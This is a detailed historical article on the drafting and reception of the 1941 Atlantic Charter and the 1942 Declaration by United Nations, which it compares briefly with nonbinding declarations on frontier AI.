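# The Atlantic Charter and the 1942 Declaration by United Nations: principles declared before institutions existed, and the comparison with AI declarations

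## What were the Atlantic Charter and the Declaration by United Nations?

The Atlantic Charter was a joint statement of eight principles for the world after the Second World War. US President Franklin D. Roosevelt and British Prime Minister Winston Churchill issued it on 14 August 1941, after meeting in secret aboard warships off Newfoundland. No signed original ever existed, although official histories often describe the two men as signing it.

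The Declaration by United Nations was a short pledge dated 1 January 1942. In it, 26 governments endorsed the Atlantic Charter and promised to use their full resources against whichever Axis powers (Germany, Italy, Japan and their partners) they were at war with, and not to make a separate peace. Another 21 governments joined later. In 1945 the members of this alliance founded a permanent world organization and gave it the alliance's name, the United Nations.

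Neither document provided for a council, a court, a budget or a staff, which came years later through a treaty. This sequence is relevant again because governments have issued a series of nonbinding declarations on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) since a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Whether binding institutions will follow is an open question.

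### The war in 1941

By June 1941 the Axis held almost all of Europe, and London hosted nine governments in exile, the recognized governments of occupied countries working from abroad. That count comes from *Preparatory Years*, the United Nations' account of its own origins. On 22 June Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Three weeks later Britain and the Soviet Union, which had distrusted each other for two decades, agreed to fight Germany together. The Foreign Office printed the agreement in *Joint Action in the War Against Germany* (1941).

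The United States was still neutral in law, though hardly in practice. In March, Congress had passed the Lend-Lease Act, which allowed the president to supply arms to countries fighting the Axis. In *Message to Congress on the Atlantic Meeting with Prime Minister Churchill*, Roosevelt (1941) treated American aid to the democracies as settled national policy. *Statement on the Atlantic Charter Meeting with Prime Minister Churchill* (Roosevelt, 1941), the communiqué that made the eight principles public, was largely about supply. It reported talks on munitions for Britain and on the needs of the Soviet Union before presenting the principles at the end.

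With the Charter, the neutral United States joined Britain, which was at war, in stating war aims, meaning what a government says it is fighting for, including the peace it wants afterwards. In *What's the Context?* (2021), the British Foreign Office's historians write that Churchill accepted some principles he disliked because he wanted a public link between British war aims and American aspirations. They add that the meeting helped Roosevelt answer Americans who argued that Britain was only trying to drag their country into the war. They also concede some truth in the criticism that the conference and the Charter had more symbolism than substance.

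Public reaction to the Atlantic Charter was modest at first. Three weeks after its publication, The Spectator (1941), a British weekly, complained that there had been less discussion of it than one might expect. Readers were more curious about what the generals and admirals had agreed in private.

On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, and within days the United States was at war with all three main Axis powers. Roosevelt could now promise American forces, which he could not do in August. The Office of the Historian's *Thursday, January 1, 1942*, part of the US diplomatic record, lists a 10 p.m. White House meeting to sign the Declaration by United Nations.

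### Two meanings of "United Nations"

From January 1942 until 1945, "the United Nations" meant the military alliance of governments that had signed the Declaration. Roosevelt had proposed the name. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47, the San Francisco conference of 1945 unanimously adopted it for today's UN organization as a tribute to Roosevelt, who had died shortly before the delegates met.

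The wartime name also marked a change in the American position. In the First World War, the United States fought alongside the Allies as an "Associated Power". The Office of the Historian's *The Paris Peace Conference and the Treaty of Versailles* explains that this status left it free of the Allies' earlier agreements on dividing up territory. In 1942 the United States belonged to the alliance and made the same two pledges as the other signatories.

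Accounts differ on how much connects the wartime alliance called the United Nations to the postwar organization. An openDemocracy essay on the wartime origins of the UN calls it a travesty of the facts to start the story in 1945, because Roosevelt and Churchill had already created the United Nations to win the war and lay the foundations of a peace. The essay has a good case regarding the name and the states invited to the San Francisco conference. According to the United Nations, only states that had declared war on Germany and Japan and subscribed to the Declaration by March 1945 were invited. But the 1942 alliance had no charter of its own and no permanent political organs, and the organization's legal powers date from the 1945 treaty.

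### The Fourteen Points and the League of Nations

Time magazine remarked that Roosevelt and Churchill undoubtedly had a precedent in mind when they put their peace aims in writing. That precedent was the fourteen points for a peace settlement that President Woodrow Wilson set out in an address to Congress on 8 January 1918, drawing on the work of about 150 scholars. Eight of the points dealt with particular territories, such as Belgium and Poland. The other six were general: open diplomacy, freedom of the seas, equal trade conditions, fewer armaments, a fair settlement of colonial claims and, as the fourteenth, "a general association of nations". The US National Archives' *President Woodrow Wilson's 14 Points (1918)* describes how the Allies fired copies of the points behind enemy lines in rockets and shells to weaken the other side's will to fight. Sources disagree about how much of the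 programme survived the peace conference. The National Archives says that the British and French leaders scuttled most of it, while The Spectator insisted in 1941 that the Allies had applied Wilson's principles with very few exceptions. Both accounts can be partly right, since The Spectator was counting territorial solutions and the National Archives was referring to the harsh terms for Germany. The fourteenth point is not in dispute, because the association of nations did come into being.

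That association was the League of Nations. Its founding document, the Covenant, formed the first part of the Treaty of Versailles, and the League began work on 10 January 1920. The United States never joined. Opponents in the Senate objected most to Article 10, on collective security, which they thought gave the country's war powers to the League's Council. According to Annenberg Classroom, the Senate rejected the treaty by 53 votes to 38 in 1919, and in 1920 it voted 49 to 35 in favour, seven votes short of the necessary two-thirds. In the 1920s the League settled several disputes between smaller states, including a border conflict between Greece and Bulgaria in 1925, but it could do little against a great power. According to the UNOG Library's *History of the League of Nations (1919-1946)*, neither the Council nor the Assembly could agree on sanctions after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931,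 and when Italy attacked Ethiopia in 1935 the members did not impose the oil sanctions that might have stopped it. Japan and Germany announced their withdrawal in 1933. By 1939 the League had failed at its main task, although UN Geneva notes that its work on health, refugees and other technical matters continued and took 60 per cent of that year's budget.

The leaders of 1941 could learn from this history that a statement of war aims could lead to a real institution within two years, but that the chief author's own country might refuse to join it.

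The Spectator's article compared the Atlantic Charter with Wilson's Fourteen Points. Disarmament, trade and freedom of the seas appear in both. The Charter's third point explicitly includes self-determination, the principle that a people may choose its own government. Wilson did not list this as a general principle among the Fourteen Points, though many people associate it with them; the nearest thing is a passage earlier in his speech about each nation determining its own institutions. Wilson asked outright for an association of nations, while the Charter refers only in passing to "a wider and permanent system of general security". The Spectator treated these as the same idea, which was generous, because a security system need not be an organization with members and rules. It was more accurate in noting that Wilson had spoken for one government, whereas two governments had agreed on the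 text of the Charter.

### The Declaration of St James's Palace

The Allies issued a joint statement of their aims in the war before the Atlantic Charter. On 12 June 1941, before the German invasion of the Soviet Union, representatives of fourteen governments and authorities met at St James's Palace in London. They came from Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, from eight governments in exile (those of Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Greece, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Yugoslavia) and from General Charles de Gaulle's Free French movement. UN Montenegro's *The Story of the Charter* calls the conference the first formal action of the Allies to work together for the preservation of peace.

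They passed three resolutions, which appear in the Inter-Allied Review's *Fourteen Allies Vow to Fight Until Victory Is Won* (1941). In the first, they pledged to fight on until victory and to help one another "to the utmost of their respective capacities". In the second, they judged that no settled peace was possible while free peoples lived under German domination or the threat of it. In the third, they said that the only true basis of lasting peace was the willing cooperation of free peoples in a world where all might enjoy "economic and social security", and that they intended to work together to that end in war and peace. New Zealand's Otago Daily Times printed the text two days later in *A United Front* (1941).

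The St James's Palace resolutions outlined much of what followed. Social security reappeared in the fifth point of the Atlantic Charter, and the undertaking of mutual help in a stronger form in the Declaration by United Nations. The resolutions contain no explicit promise not to make a separate peace, although later summaries often credit the meeting with one. Britain and the Soviet Union exchanged that promise in their Moscow agreement a month after the meeting, and it became general among the Allies only with the Declaration of January 1942.

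The London declaration was weak because of who its parties were. Apart from Britain and the dominions, almost all of them represented occupied countries, and the United States and the Soviet Union, which would do most to decide the war, were absent. The parties also didn't propose any body to carry out their intentions.

### Timeline, June 1941 to June 1945

- 12 June 1941: Fourteen Allied governments and authorities adopt the Declaration of St James's Palace in London.
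- 22 June 1941: Germany invades the Soviet Union.
- 12 July 1941: Britain and the Soviet Union agree in Moscow on joint action against Germany.
- 14 August 1941: Roosevelt and Churchill publish the Atlantic Charter, two days after settling its text.
- 24 September 1941: A second Allied conference in London, now with a Soviet representative, endorses the Charter's principles.
- 7 December 1941: Japan attacks Pearl Harbor, and the United States enters the war.
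- 1 January 1942: The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China sign the Declaration by United Nations in Washington; 22 more governments sign the next day.
- 5 June 1942: Mexico becomes the first further government to join the Declaration.
- 18 October to 1 November 1943: At a conference in Moscow, the four leading powers declare that the world needs a general international organization.
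- 28 November to 1 December 1943: Roosevelt, Churchill and the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin meet in Tehran and promise to work together in the peace as well as the war.
- 21 August to 7 October 1944: The four powers draft proposals for the organization at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington.
- 4 to 11 February 1945: At Yalta, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settle the voting rules of the future Security Council and call a founding conference.
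- 5 March 1945: The invitations go out.
- 12 April 1945: Roosevelt dies, and President Harry Truman keeps to the plan.
- 25 April 1945: The conference opens in San Francisco.
- 26 June 1945: Representatives of 50 countries sign the UN Charter; Poland signs later as the 51st founding member.

Planners used the phrase "general international organization" to mean a permanent body open to states in general. According to the UN, the Moscow declaration of 1943 was the first official document to mention such a body explicitly, more than two years after the Atlantic Charter.

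### Binding and nonbinding texts

A text is binding when the governments that accept it take on a legal duty. If one of them breaks its word, it violates international law and the others can demand a remedy. In a nonbinding declaration, governments state intentions or principles without taking on a legal duty. A government that goes back on the declaration may lose trust abroad or votes at home, but nobody has a legal claim against it.

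A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding in international law. American officials use the word more narrowly, for an agreement that the Senate has approved by a two-thirds vote. The Treaty of Versailles bound the states that ratified it, but it never became a treaty for the United States because the Senate did not approve it. An executive agreement is an international agreement that a US president concludes without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, but it can still bind the United States in its relations with other states.

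The United States and Britain classified the Atlantic Charter and the Declaration by United Nations differently. The US Statutes at Large prints *Declaration by United Nations* (1942) with the Charter under the heading "International Agreements Other Than Treaties", and the State Department's *United Nations. Cooperative war effort* (1942) includes both texts as number 236 in its Executive Agreement Series. The British Foreign Office published both in the Treaty Series, as *Joint Declaration by United Nations* (1942). Inclusion in an official series is weak evidence of legal force, since the British pamphlet also reprints the Axis powers' 1940 pact for reference.

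A government adheres to a declaration by formally joining it after others have made it. The Declaration by United Nations was open to any nation giving material help "in the struggle for victory over Hitlerism", and a government joined by writing to the State Department. Only governments could adhere. French forces abroad had fought on since 1940, but France could not adhere until de Gaulle's committee had constituted itself as a government. The Danish minister in Washington announced the support of all free Danes for the Allied cause, but occupied Denmark had no government able to adhere. It joined the other nations only when the San Francisco conference admitted it in 1945.

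## Why does the Atlantic Charter promise a security system but name no organization?

The Atlantic Charter refers to a future "system of general security" because Churchill wanted to mention an international organization and Roosevelt would not. They agreed on the phrase on 11 August 1941, during their shipboard meeting in Placentia Bay, Newfoundland. Sumner Welles, the US Under Secretary of State, and Sir Alexander Cadogan, the most senior official in the British Foreign Office, did much of the drafting. Welles wrote memoranda of the talks while still at sea, and Churchill reported to the War Cabinet when he got home, so historians can trace most of the changes between drafts.

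### The eight points

Roosevelt and Churchill, in *Text of the Atlantic Charter*, set out the following points on behalf of their two countries:

1. They "seek no aggrandizement, territorial or other".
2. They "desire to see no territorial changes" without the free consent of the people affected.
3. They "respect the right of all peoples" to choose their own form of government, and wish to see self-government restored to those who lost it by force.
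4. They "will endeavor, with due respect for their existing obligations", to further the access of all states, victors and vanquished, to trade and raw materials on equal terms.
5. They "desire to bring about the fullest collaboration" between nations, for the sake of social security, economic advancement and better working conditions.
6. They "hope to see established a peace", after the "final destruction of the Nazi tyranny", in which nations are safe within their borders and people live free from fear and want.
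7. Under such a peace, everyone should be able to cross the seas "without hindrance".
8. They "believe" that all nations must give up the use of force, and that it is essential to disarm potential aggressors until there is a "wider and permanent system of general security"; they "will likewise aid and encourage" other steps to reduce armaments.

Only two passages describe what the governments would do in future, which was to try to widen access to trade and to encourage measures to reduce armaments. In the first point they renounced gains for themselves, and in the third they professed respect for a right, which implies some limit on their own behaviour. Everything else is a desire, a hope or a belief. The reference to a security system is among the weakest passages, because it comes in a subordinate clause of a sentence about disarmament. Roosevelt and Churchill assumed that such a system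 would come but did not undertake to create it.

Official copies differ slightly. The United Nations yearbook has "economic adjustment" in the fifth point where other texts have "advancement".

### Four days of drafting

Roosevelt suggested a joint declaration of principles, according to Churchill's (1941) memorandum to the War Cabinet of 20 August. Some historians have claimed that Welles brought a draft. *Economic diplomacy at the Atlantic Conference* (1984), an article about the trade negotiations, found no evidence of one: no copy had come to light in official records, and a researcher with access to Welles's papers had not seen one there.

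The earliest known draft is British. Cadogan wrote it after the four men talked at dinner on 9 August, and he told Welles about it before lunch the next day. Welles (1941), in *Memorandum of Conversation by Under Secretary of State Welles, 10 Aug 1941*, copied out its five points. The first two appear unchanged in the final Charter. The third included a defence of freedom of speech and thought, without which a people's choice of government "must be illusory". The fourth concerned the fair distribution of essential produce. In the fifth, the two countries sought a peace that would give all states security "by effective international organization".

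Welles rewrote the draft on the morning of 11 August, and Roosevelt approved the new version before Churchill came aboard the American cruiser *Augusta* at eleven o'clock. Cadogan's preamble had described the two leaders as meeting to "concert the means" of defending their countries against Nazi aggression. Welles left this out because it would have sounded like an alliance. He replaced the line about free speech with the wish to see self-government restored. A new seventh and last point, which Roosevelt had initiated, called for the disarmament of nations that might use force outside their frontiers, but the draft no longer mentioned an international organization.

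At the meeting Churchill asked for the words "sovereign rights and" before "self-government". The addition fitted occupied states such as Norway better than it fitted colonies, which mattered in a later quarrel. He then cabled the draft to Clement Attlee, who was in charge of the government in his absence. According to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1941), the same telegrams also dealt with a draft ultimatum to Japan and a British plan to seize the Canary Islands. The War Cabinet met at 1.45 a.m. on 12 August and proposed different wording on trade and a new paragraph on labour standards and social security, which became the fifth point of the Charter. According to the minutes of the War Cabinet (1941) for 19 August, Churchill said that Roosevelt had been very pleased with the new paragraph.

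Roosevelt and Churchill agreed on the final text at about noon on 12 August, apart from a few changes that London and the British embassy in Washington later made by telephone. The table shows the two disputed passages in successive drafts.

| Draft | Trade | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Cadogan, 10 August | "fair and equitable distribution of essential produce" | security "by effective international organization" |
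| Welles and Roosevelt, morning of 11 August | access to markets and raw materials "without discrimination and on equal terms" | disarmament of possible aggressors, with no mention of what would follow |
| Churchill, afternoon of 11 August | access to trade and raw materials "on equal terms", subject to "existing obligations" | disarmament pending "a wider and more permanent system of general security" |
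| Published text, 14 August | the same qualification | "a wider and permanent system of general security" |

### The dispute over trade

Under agreements made at Ottawa in 1932, Britain and the dominions charged lower tariffs on one another's goods than on foreign goods. The Roosevelt administration had opposed such arrangements, known as imperial preference, almost since it took office. Welles brought up trade with Cadogan on the first day of the conference. In *Memorandum of Conversation by Under Secretary of State Welles*, Welles (1941) describes complaining that the economist John Maynard Keynes, who had been discussing the terms of Lend-Lease aid in Washington, seemed to want to continue after the war the kind of trade controls that Welles blamed for the world's collapse. Cadogan answered, off the record, that he had been "bitterly opposed" to the Ottawa agreements himself, but he did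 not know what Churchill thought.

When Churchill read the American wording on 11 August, he immediately asked whether it applied to the Ottawa agreements. Welles said that of course it did. Welles's memorandum of the argument that followed, included in the U.S. Department of State's *The Atlantic Charter (1941)*, gives much more space to trade than to postwar security.

Churchill said that he too had always opposed the Ottawa agreements on imperial preference, but that he could not commit the dominions and would need at least a week to get their views by telegraph. Welles pointed out that the phrase "they will endeavor to further" did not imply an immediate contractual obligation. The point mattered to Roosevelt because it would assure the German and Italian peoples that they would have a fair economic opportunity after the war.

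Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser on aid to Britain, found it inconceivable that the issue should hold up the declaration, and he suggested that Welles and Cadogan look for other wording. Welles objected that any further change would destroy the passage's value, because they disagreed about a vital principle that no rewording could resolve. If the two governments could not agree to work for freer trade, he said, they "might as well throw in the sponge". Roosevelt still asked Churchill to try redrafting the passage.

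In his redraft, Churchill removed "without discrimination", replaced "markets" with "trade" and added "with due respect for their existing obligations". Since the Ottawa agreements were existing obligations, Britain could endorse equal access in principle and keep its preferences. Churchill assured the Cabinet that the added phrase applied to the whole paragraph and protected Britain's position sufficiently.

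Accounts of Roosevelt's reaction conflict. Welles (1941), in *Memorandum of Conversation by Under Secretary of State Welles, 11 Aug 1941*, wrote that the redraft went well beyond the minimum he had instructions to accept, and that Roosevelt thought it better than he had expected Churchill to concede. Churchill told the War Cabinet a week later that the president had been somewhat reluctant. Welles is probably the more reliable witness, because he dated his memorandum the same day and had no obvious reason to present the retreat favorably after arguing against it. Churchill may also have been thinking of the Cabinet's alternative wording, which Roosevelt rejected on 12 August.

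*Economic diplomacy at the Atlantic Conference* treats the result as a diplomatic defeat for the United States and calls Welles's proposals injudicious. It adds that Churchill evaded full consultation with his Cabinet and ignored some of its advice that, if followed, would have left the Americans worse off. Churchill said that a second telegram, setting out the Cabinet's misgivings about the trade point, arrived only after he and Roosevelt had finished. He had been willing to stay another day if necessary. Welles saw no practical reason to wait, and Roosevelt agreed, so the Americans were at least partly responsible for the hurry. Secretary of State Cordell Hull was unhappy with the wording, and Churchill's clarification a few weeks later did not satisfy him.

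### The dispute over security

Churchill had already declared himself enthusiastically in favour of disarming aggressors. Towards the end of the meeting on 11 August, he asked whether Roosevelt would also support some kind of "effective international organization", as in the British draft.

Roosevelt refused to mention an international organization because he thought it would arouse suspicion and opposition in the United States, where the Senate had kept the country out of the League of Nations twenty years earlier. He also opposed creating a new League Assembly, at least until an international police force made up of the United States and Britain had had time to operate. Churchill warned that extreme internationalists would dislike the omission. Roosevelt replied that the time had come to be realistic, and Churchill agreed.

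By his own account to the Cabinet, Churchill told Roosevelt that the public in England would be disappointed if the two governments showed no intention of establishing an international organization after the war, and he promised to look for a suitable change. That afternoon he proposed adding that the disarmament of aggressors was essential "pending the establishment of a wider and more permanent system of general security". The text no longer mentioned an "organization", but it now provided for a security system to follow the period of Anglo-American policing.

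Cadogan showed the new text to Welles aboard the British battleship *Prince of Wales*. Cadogan thought Churchill was probably exaggerating the strength of the League's supporters in Britain. Still, he said, it would be "a tragic thing" to deal only with the transition after the war and leave out the organization that should follow it. Welles agreed, but told him that Roosevelt would have to decide.

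Roosevelt accepted the amendment without question. According to Welles, he found it desirable because it made clear that a transition period had to come before "the permanent international organization." In private, then, the president seems to have understood "system" to mean an organization, but that morning he had refused to say so in public or to let such a body begin work as soon as the war ended. This reading is tentative because it relies on Welles's paraphrases, and Welles himself wanted an organization.

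Welles thought a different part of the paragraph was more dangerous. If a great power publicly called the disarmament of aggressors essential, he reasoned, people would infer that it meant to act on this. He expected isolationists to say that the United States was going to war to disarm Germany, possibly Japan, and in theory even the Soviet Union. Roosevelt replied that the passage described an objective for after victory, and that an enormous majority of Americans would support it. He evidently expected less trouble from a promise to disarm the enemy than from a revival of the League, although disarmament could require a great deal of force.

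Welles also said he was discouraged because he thought he had heard Roosevelt say that morning that nothing could be more futile than to reconstitute a body like the League Assembly. If Britain and the United States were going to police the world, he argued, the smaller powers would need an assembly where they could complain and make recommendations to the governments doing the policing. He called it the most effective "safety valve" possible. Roosevelt said he agreed fully and had meant only that no council or assembly could exercise the League's powers during the transition. Welles added that it would be impossible to exclude the Latin American republics, or occupied countries such as Norway and the Netherlands, from the policing arrangement. Roosevelt suggested that they might join it "ostensibly", since they could contribute little in practice. Hopkins was also at the morning meeting,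 but Welles records nothing from him on security.

The telephone revision removed the word "more" before "permanent". Churchill listed this as the only change that was not purely verbal, but did not say who had asked for it. A "more permanent" system could have implied that the Anglo-American police force would also be long-lasting, whereas in the published text only the later system is described as permanent.

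### What Roosevelt and Churchill wanted

Roosevelt had been asking for a different kind of public statement for a month. On 14 July he cabled Churchill about rumours that Britain was promising territory to its allies, including Trieste to Yugoslavia. He recalled the trouble that promises to Italy had caused in 1919, and suggested that Churchill announce that Britain had made no postwar commitments on "territories, populations or economies". He offered to back the announcement in very strong terms, but by 1 August Churchill had not made it. At the conference Cadogan told Welles that Britain had made no territorial commitments. The one possible exception was that it had told Yugoslavia that the status of Istria, then Italian, might well come up for reconsideration after the war. The first two points of the Charter gave Roosevelt much of the reassurance he had sought.

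Roosevelt also wanted to state publicly that the military talks had produced no future commitments beyond those the Lend-Lease Act authorized. He said this would make it impossible for extreme isolationists to allege secret agreements. Churchill objected strongly that German propagandists would exploit the denial and that people in the occupied countries would lose heart. The two men agreed to say instead that their staffs had discussed supplies under the Act. If anyone asked about other agreements, Roosevelt could reply that there was nothing to add.

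Churchill was less interested in the principles than in American help to win the war. He had come hoping for a strong joint warning to Japan, which he considered of the highest importance, but Roosevelt promised only to deliver a warning of his own. Churchill was struck that a country "still technically neutral" had joined a belligerent in making the Charter. In ordinary times, he wrote, the phrase about the final destruction of Nazi tyranny would have implied warlike action. He read the last paragraph as a clear indication that the United States would help Britain police the world until a better order was in place. Roosevelt had told him this, but the published text does not mention policing or specify who would carry out the disarmament.

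Churchill did care about the principles, though. He told the War Cabinet that they reflected lessons from 1917–18. This time the Allies would disarm their enemies rather than declare that there would be no more war, and they would not try to ruin German trade, because impoverishing a large nation would harm the world.

### What the vague wording gained and cost

The vague wording let Roosevelt and Churchill finish quickly. They agreed on the text two days after Cadogan's draft, and Roosevelt did not have to consult Congress or Churchill the dominions. Naming an organization would have reopened the American argument about the League when, as Churchill told his colleagues, the president was "skating on pretty thin ice" with Congress. The wording was also easy to reuse. An American draft of 1943, in the U.S. Department of State's *Roosevelt Papers*, repeats the phrase about a wider and permanent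 system word for word.

The vagueness did not entirely protect Roosevelt from criticism. The United Press reported on 14 August that reactions in Congress were mixed and some opponents of intervention attacked the declaration as another step towards war. In Britain, where the government had encouraged people to expect important news, many felt let down. The Ministry of Information's *Weekly Report by Home Intelligence* (1941), a secret survey of public opinion, described Attlee's broadcast of the text as "something of an anti-climax". Some people were disappointed that the meeting had produced only principles, although they warmly approved of them and were glad to have an authoritative statement of war aims at last. Many also assumed that the two leaders had secretly made far-reaching decisions.

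The Charter's wording also left questions unsettled. The trade point accommodated both free trade and imperial preference, so the two governments still had to resolve their disagreement. On security, they had not said who would belong to the new system, when it would begin or what powers it would have.

### A press release or a programme for the postwar world?

The Atlantic Charter was issued as a press release. The American text opens by announcing a "signed" statement, issued "for the information of the Press". The word "signed" may help explain why people later believed that a signed original existed. The White House Historical Association describes the Charter as neither a treaty requiring Senate approval nor a state paper, but "a thinly disguised statement of war aims". The Foreign Office's historians similarly concede that it had more symbolism than substance. Churchill made a larger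 claim at the time. According to UK Parliament records, he told the House of Commons on 9 September 1941 that the declaration contained the broad principles that "guide and govern" the actions of the two governments and peoples.

Historians who argue that the Charter had real effects point to what came after it. Wertheim (2019), in *Instrumental Internationalism*, quotes several of them and disagrees. Dan Plesch traces the UN organization to the wartime alliance's declaration, and that declaration to the Charter. Elizabeth Borgwardt argues that the Charter "prefigured" the collective security of the 1945 UN Charter, along with the Nuremberg trials and the postwar financial institutions. David Reynolds argues that it became one of the benchmarks for a new international order.

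Wertheim objects that this makes the sequence look inevitable. The Charter did not mention a world organization, and in 1940 and 1941 the Americans planning for the postwar period did not want one. They envisioned the United States policing the world with Britain and the white-settler dominions. State Department planners turned to a universal organization in 1942, after concluding that the American public would not accept an exclusive partnership of great powers. In his view, they wanted the organization mainly to make American leadership acceptable at home and abroad.

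The memoranda from Placentia Bay favour Wertheim's account of what Roosevelt intended in August 1941. Roosevelt proposed an Anglo-American police force, refused to name an organization and expected smaller countries to take part mostly for show. On the same afternoon, if Welles reported him correctly, he also expected a permanent organization to follow the transition and agreed that small states should have an assembly. But agreeing with an adviser in private did not commit him to anything, and Wertheim finds that he still needed convincing in 1943. Plesch and Borgwardt have a better case about the Charter's later influence, which depended on how other governments and officials used the text after Roosevelt and Churchill published it.

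## How did a statement by two governments become a pledge by twenty-six?

The Atlantic Charter gained its supporters in two steps. On 24 September 1941, nine governments and the Free French endorsed its principles at a meeting in London. In December, American officials drafted a military pact that incorporated the Charter, and 26 governments signed it on 1 and 2 January 1942. The signatories of the pact promised less about the peace than the London group had.

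### The London meeting of September 1941

The meeting was due to take place on 27 August, less than two weeks after the Charter appeared. General Sikorski, the Polish prime minister, told Biddle, the American ambassador to his government in exile, that Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia and Greece were among the governments that had asked for a delay (Biddle, 1941, *Message from Biddle to Hull*).

On 12 September the Polish Embassy (1941) in Washington raised a separate objection, telling the State Department that the Charter's second point, on territorial changes, was causing depression in Poland because Germany was killing and deporting Poles in large numbers. The embassy presumably worried that a promise to consult "the peoples concerned" would mean little once an occupier had changed who lived in a place.

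Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, presided at St James's Palace. The Soviet Union, the eight governments in exile that had met there in June and de Gaulle's representatives adopted a one-sentence resolution. In it they declared their adherence to the Charter's principles and their intention to cooperate "to the best of their ability in giving effect to ...". Eden explained that the resolution left out Britain because it was already a party to the Charter, and the dominions because they were associated with it. A German law journal later reprinted the proceedings in *Dokumente über die gegnerischen Kriegsziele* (1942), a collection of the enemy's war aims.

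In a speech, Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, agreed to the "fundamental principles" of the Charter and claimed that his government had always respected self-determination. But he added that the principles' practical application "will necessarily adapt itself to the circumstances, needs and historic peculiarities of particular countries". He did not say which countries he meant, and the qualification was broad enough to cover eastern Poland, which the Soviet Union had occupied in 1939, and the Baltic states, which it had annexed in 1940. The resolution contains no qualification, so anyone who read only the resolution would have thought that the Soviet Union had accepted the Charter without conditions.

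Other delegates recorded their own interpretations. The Dutch foreign minister, Eelco van Kleffens, took the phrase about "existing obligations", which Churchill had added to protect imperial preference, to mean that the Charter neither cancelled such obligations nor perpetuated them. If large exceptions survived, he said, the principle of equal access to trade "would degenerate into a fine phrase", as he thought it had after the previous war. Poland and Czechoslovakia jointly declared that justice did not permit treating the countries that provoked world wars the same as their victims. This was hard to reconcile with the Charter's promise of equal access to trade for "victor or vanquished".

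The delegates then discussed a second resolution, on supplying Europe with food and raw materials after its liberation. The British government would set up a bureau to collect estimates of each country's needs, and an Allied committee under the British official Sir Frederick Leith-Ross would consider the bureau's proposals. Maisky, who had accepted the eight general principles with a single reservation about their application, accepted everything in this resolution except the paragraph on the bureau. He wanted a body that represented all the governments concerned, and he wanted them to settle its structure first. Eden replied that there was nothing "sacrosanct" about the bureau and that they could discuss changes later. The United States, still neutral, asked through its ambassador for full information and for consultation on any plans, since they might affect "broader post-war arrangements".

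### What the press thought the Soviet Union and Poland had given up

Maisky's qualification did not reach every reader. A New Zealand newspaper report, the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Atlantic Charter* (1941), said he fully supported applying the eight points. The Spectator's *The Allies and the Charter* (1941) described the governments as accepting the principles "unreservedly". It argued that the Soviet Union had therefore renounced territorial gains and had to give up the Polish territory it had taken since 1939. It thought Poland had reason to be concerned too, because the inhabitants of some of Poland's former territory might now have a right to self-determination. The magazine suggested starting from the frontiers that existed before Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and changing them only in line with the Charter.

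The resolution supported The Spectator's conclusions, but the speeches did not. Maisky had left room for exceptions. The Polish representative, Edward Raczyński, said he was confident that Poland would not come out of the war with less territory and that its frontiers would allow economic development suited to the size of its population. His remarks were included in *Inter-Allied Conference Endorses Atlantic Charter* (1941), a report in Hong Kong's China Mail. Neither government had explicitly given up a claim, and both could cite the Charter in a dispute over the same land.

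The Times of London was more interested in the meeting than in the text. It thought the Soviet ambassador's presence had made the conference "an embryonic organ of a reconstituted Europe", according to the Evening Post's *Welcomed in London* (1941). But the wider alliance took shape in Washington.

### Drafting the Declaration in Washington

Churchill arrived in Washington on 22 December 1941, two weeks after Pearl Harbor, for a conference code-named Arcadia. State Department officials were already working on a joint declaration. The department's *List of Papers*, a catalogue of the conference documents, summarizes each draft. Under the first draft, dated 14 December, the United States, Britain, China, the Netherlands and other governments would pledge their full resources against the Axis and promise not to make a separate peace. The draft of 19 December named the Soviet Union among the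 parties and based the pledge on the Atlantic Charter. Judging by these summaries, the Declaration began as a military pact, and the Americans added the principles a few days later.

The same officials also drafted an agreement for a Supreme War Council, and Roosevelt asked whether it could be combined with the Declaration in one document. *Memorandum by Mr. Carlton Savage, Assistant to the Assistant Secretary of State* (Savage, 1941) describes a meeting on 27 December at which they prepared two versions. In one, the signatories stated that they needed a Supreme War Council to fight the war effectively. The other combined the Declaration with the full proposal for the council. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, remarked that the dominions would probably need a status similar to Britain's. The Americans answered that a council with many members would be unwieldy and ineffective. Roosevelt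 and Secretary of State Cordell Hull settled the signing arrangements by telephone on 31 December and postponed the council in the same conversation, so the governments signed the pledges without the body that was supposed to help carry them out.

Roosevelt and Churchill revised the text on the evening of 27 December. The Australian minister in Washington, R. G. Casey, cabled it home the next day (*Mr R. G. Casey, Minister to the United States, to Department of External Affairs*, 1941). The two leaders wanted signatures by 31 December or 1 January, before Churchill returned to Britain. They asked the Australian government to raise only points of principle and overlook minor deficiencies, because time was short and there were so many potential signatories.

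The Soviet Union had more influence on the wording than most governments. On 29 December its ambassador in Washington, Maxim Litvinov, brought Hull a list of amendments. According to *Memorandum by Mr. Savage*, Moscow had also planned a separate declaration, possibly because it assumed that the joint text was already circulating for signature.

### How Litvinov came to accept "religious freedom"

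The Atlantic Charter did not mention religion, and many Americans had criticized the omission. Roosevelt tried to repair it within days by telling Congress that the principles necessarily included freedom of religion. *Time* called this a ninth point and observed that, by declaring the addition unnecessary, Roosevelt had acknowledged that it was needed. JTA's *America Negotiates with Moscow for Religious Freedom in Russia, Roosevelt Reveals* reported that he also told a press conference he had instructed Averell Harriman, head of an American mission to Moscow, to raise religious freedom with the Soviet government.

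On 27 December Harry Hopkins suggested adding religious freedom to the new declaration, and Roosevelt raised it with Litvinov over lunch. No official record of the conversation has been found. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the lunch relies on Hopkins's biographer, Robert Sherwood, who wrote that Litvinov expected his government to object but thought it might accept "freedom of conscience". Roosevelt told Hull that afternoon that he thought he could persuade Litvinov. That evening he gave the ambassador a draft to send to Moscow, according to a second State Department *Editorial Note*.

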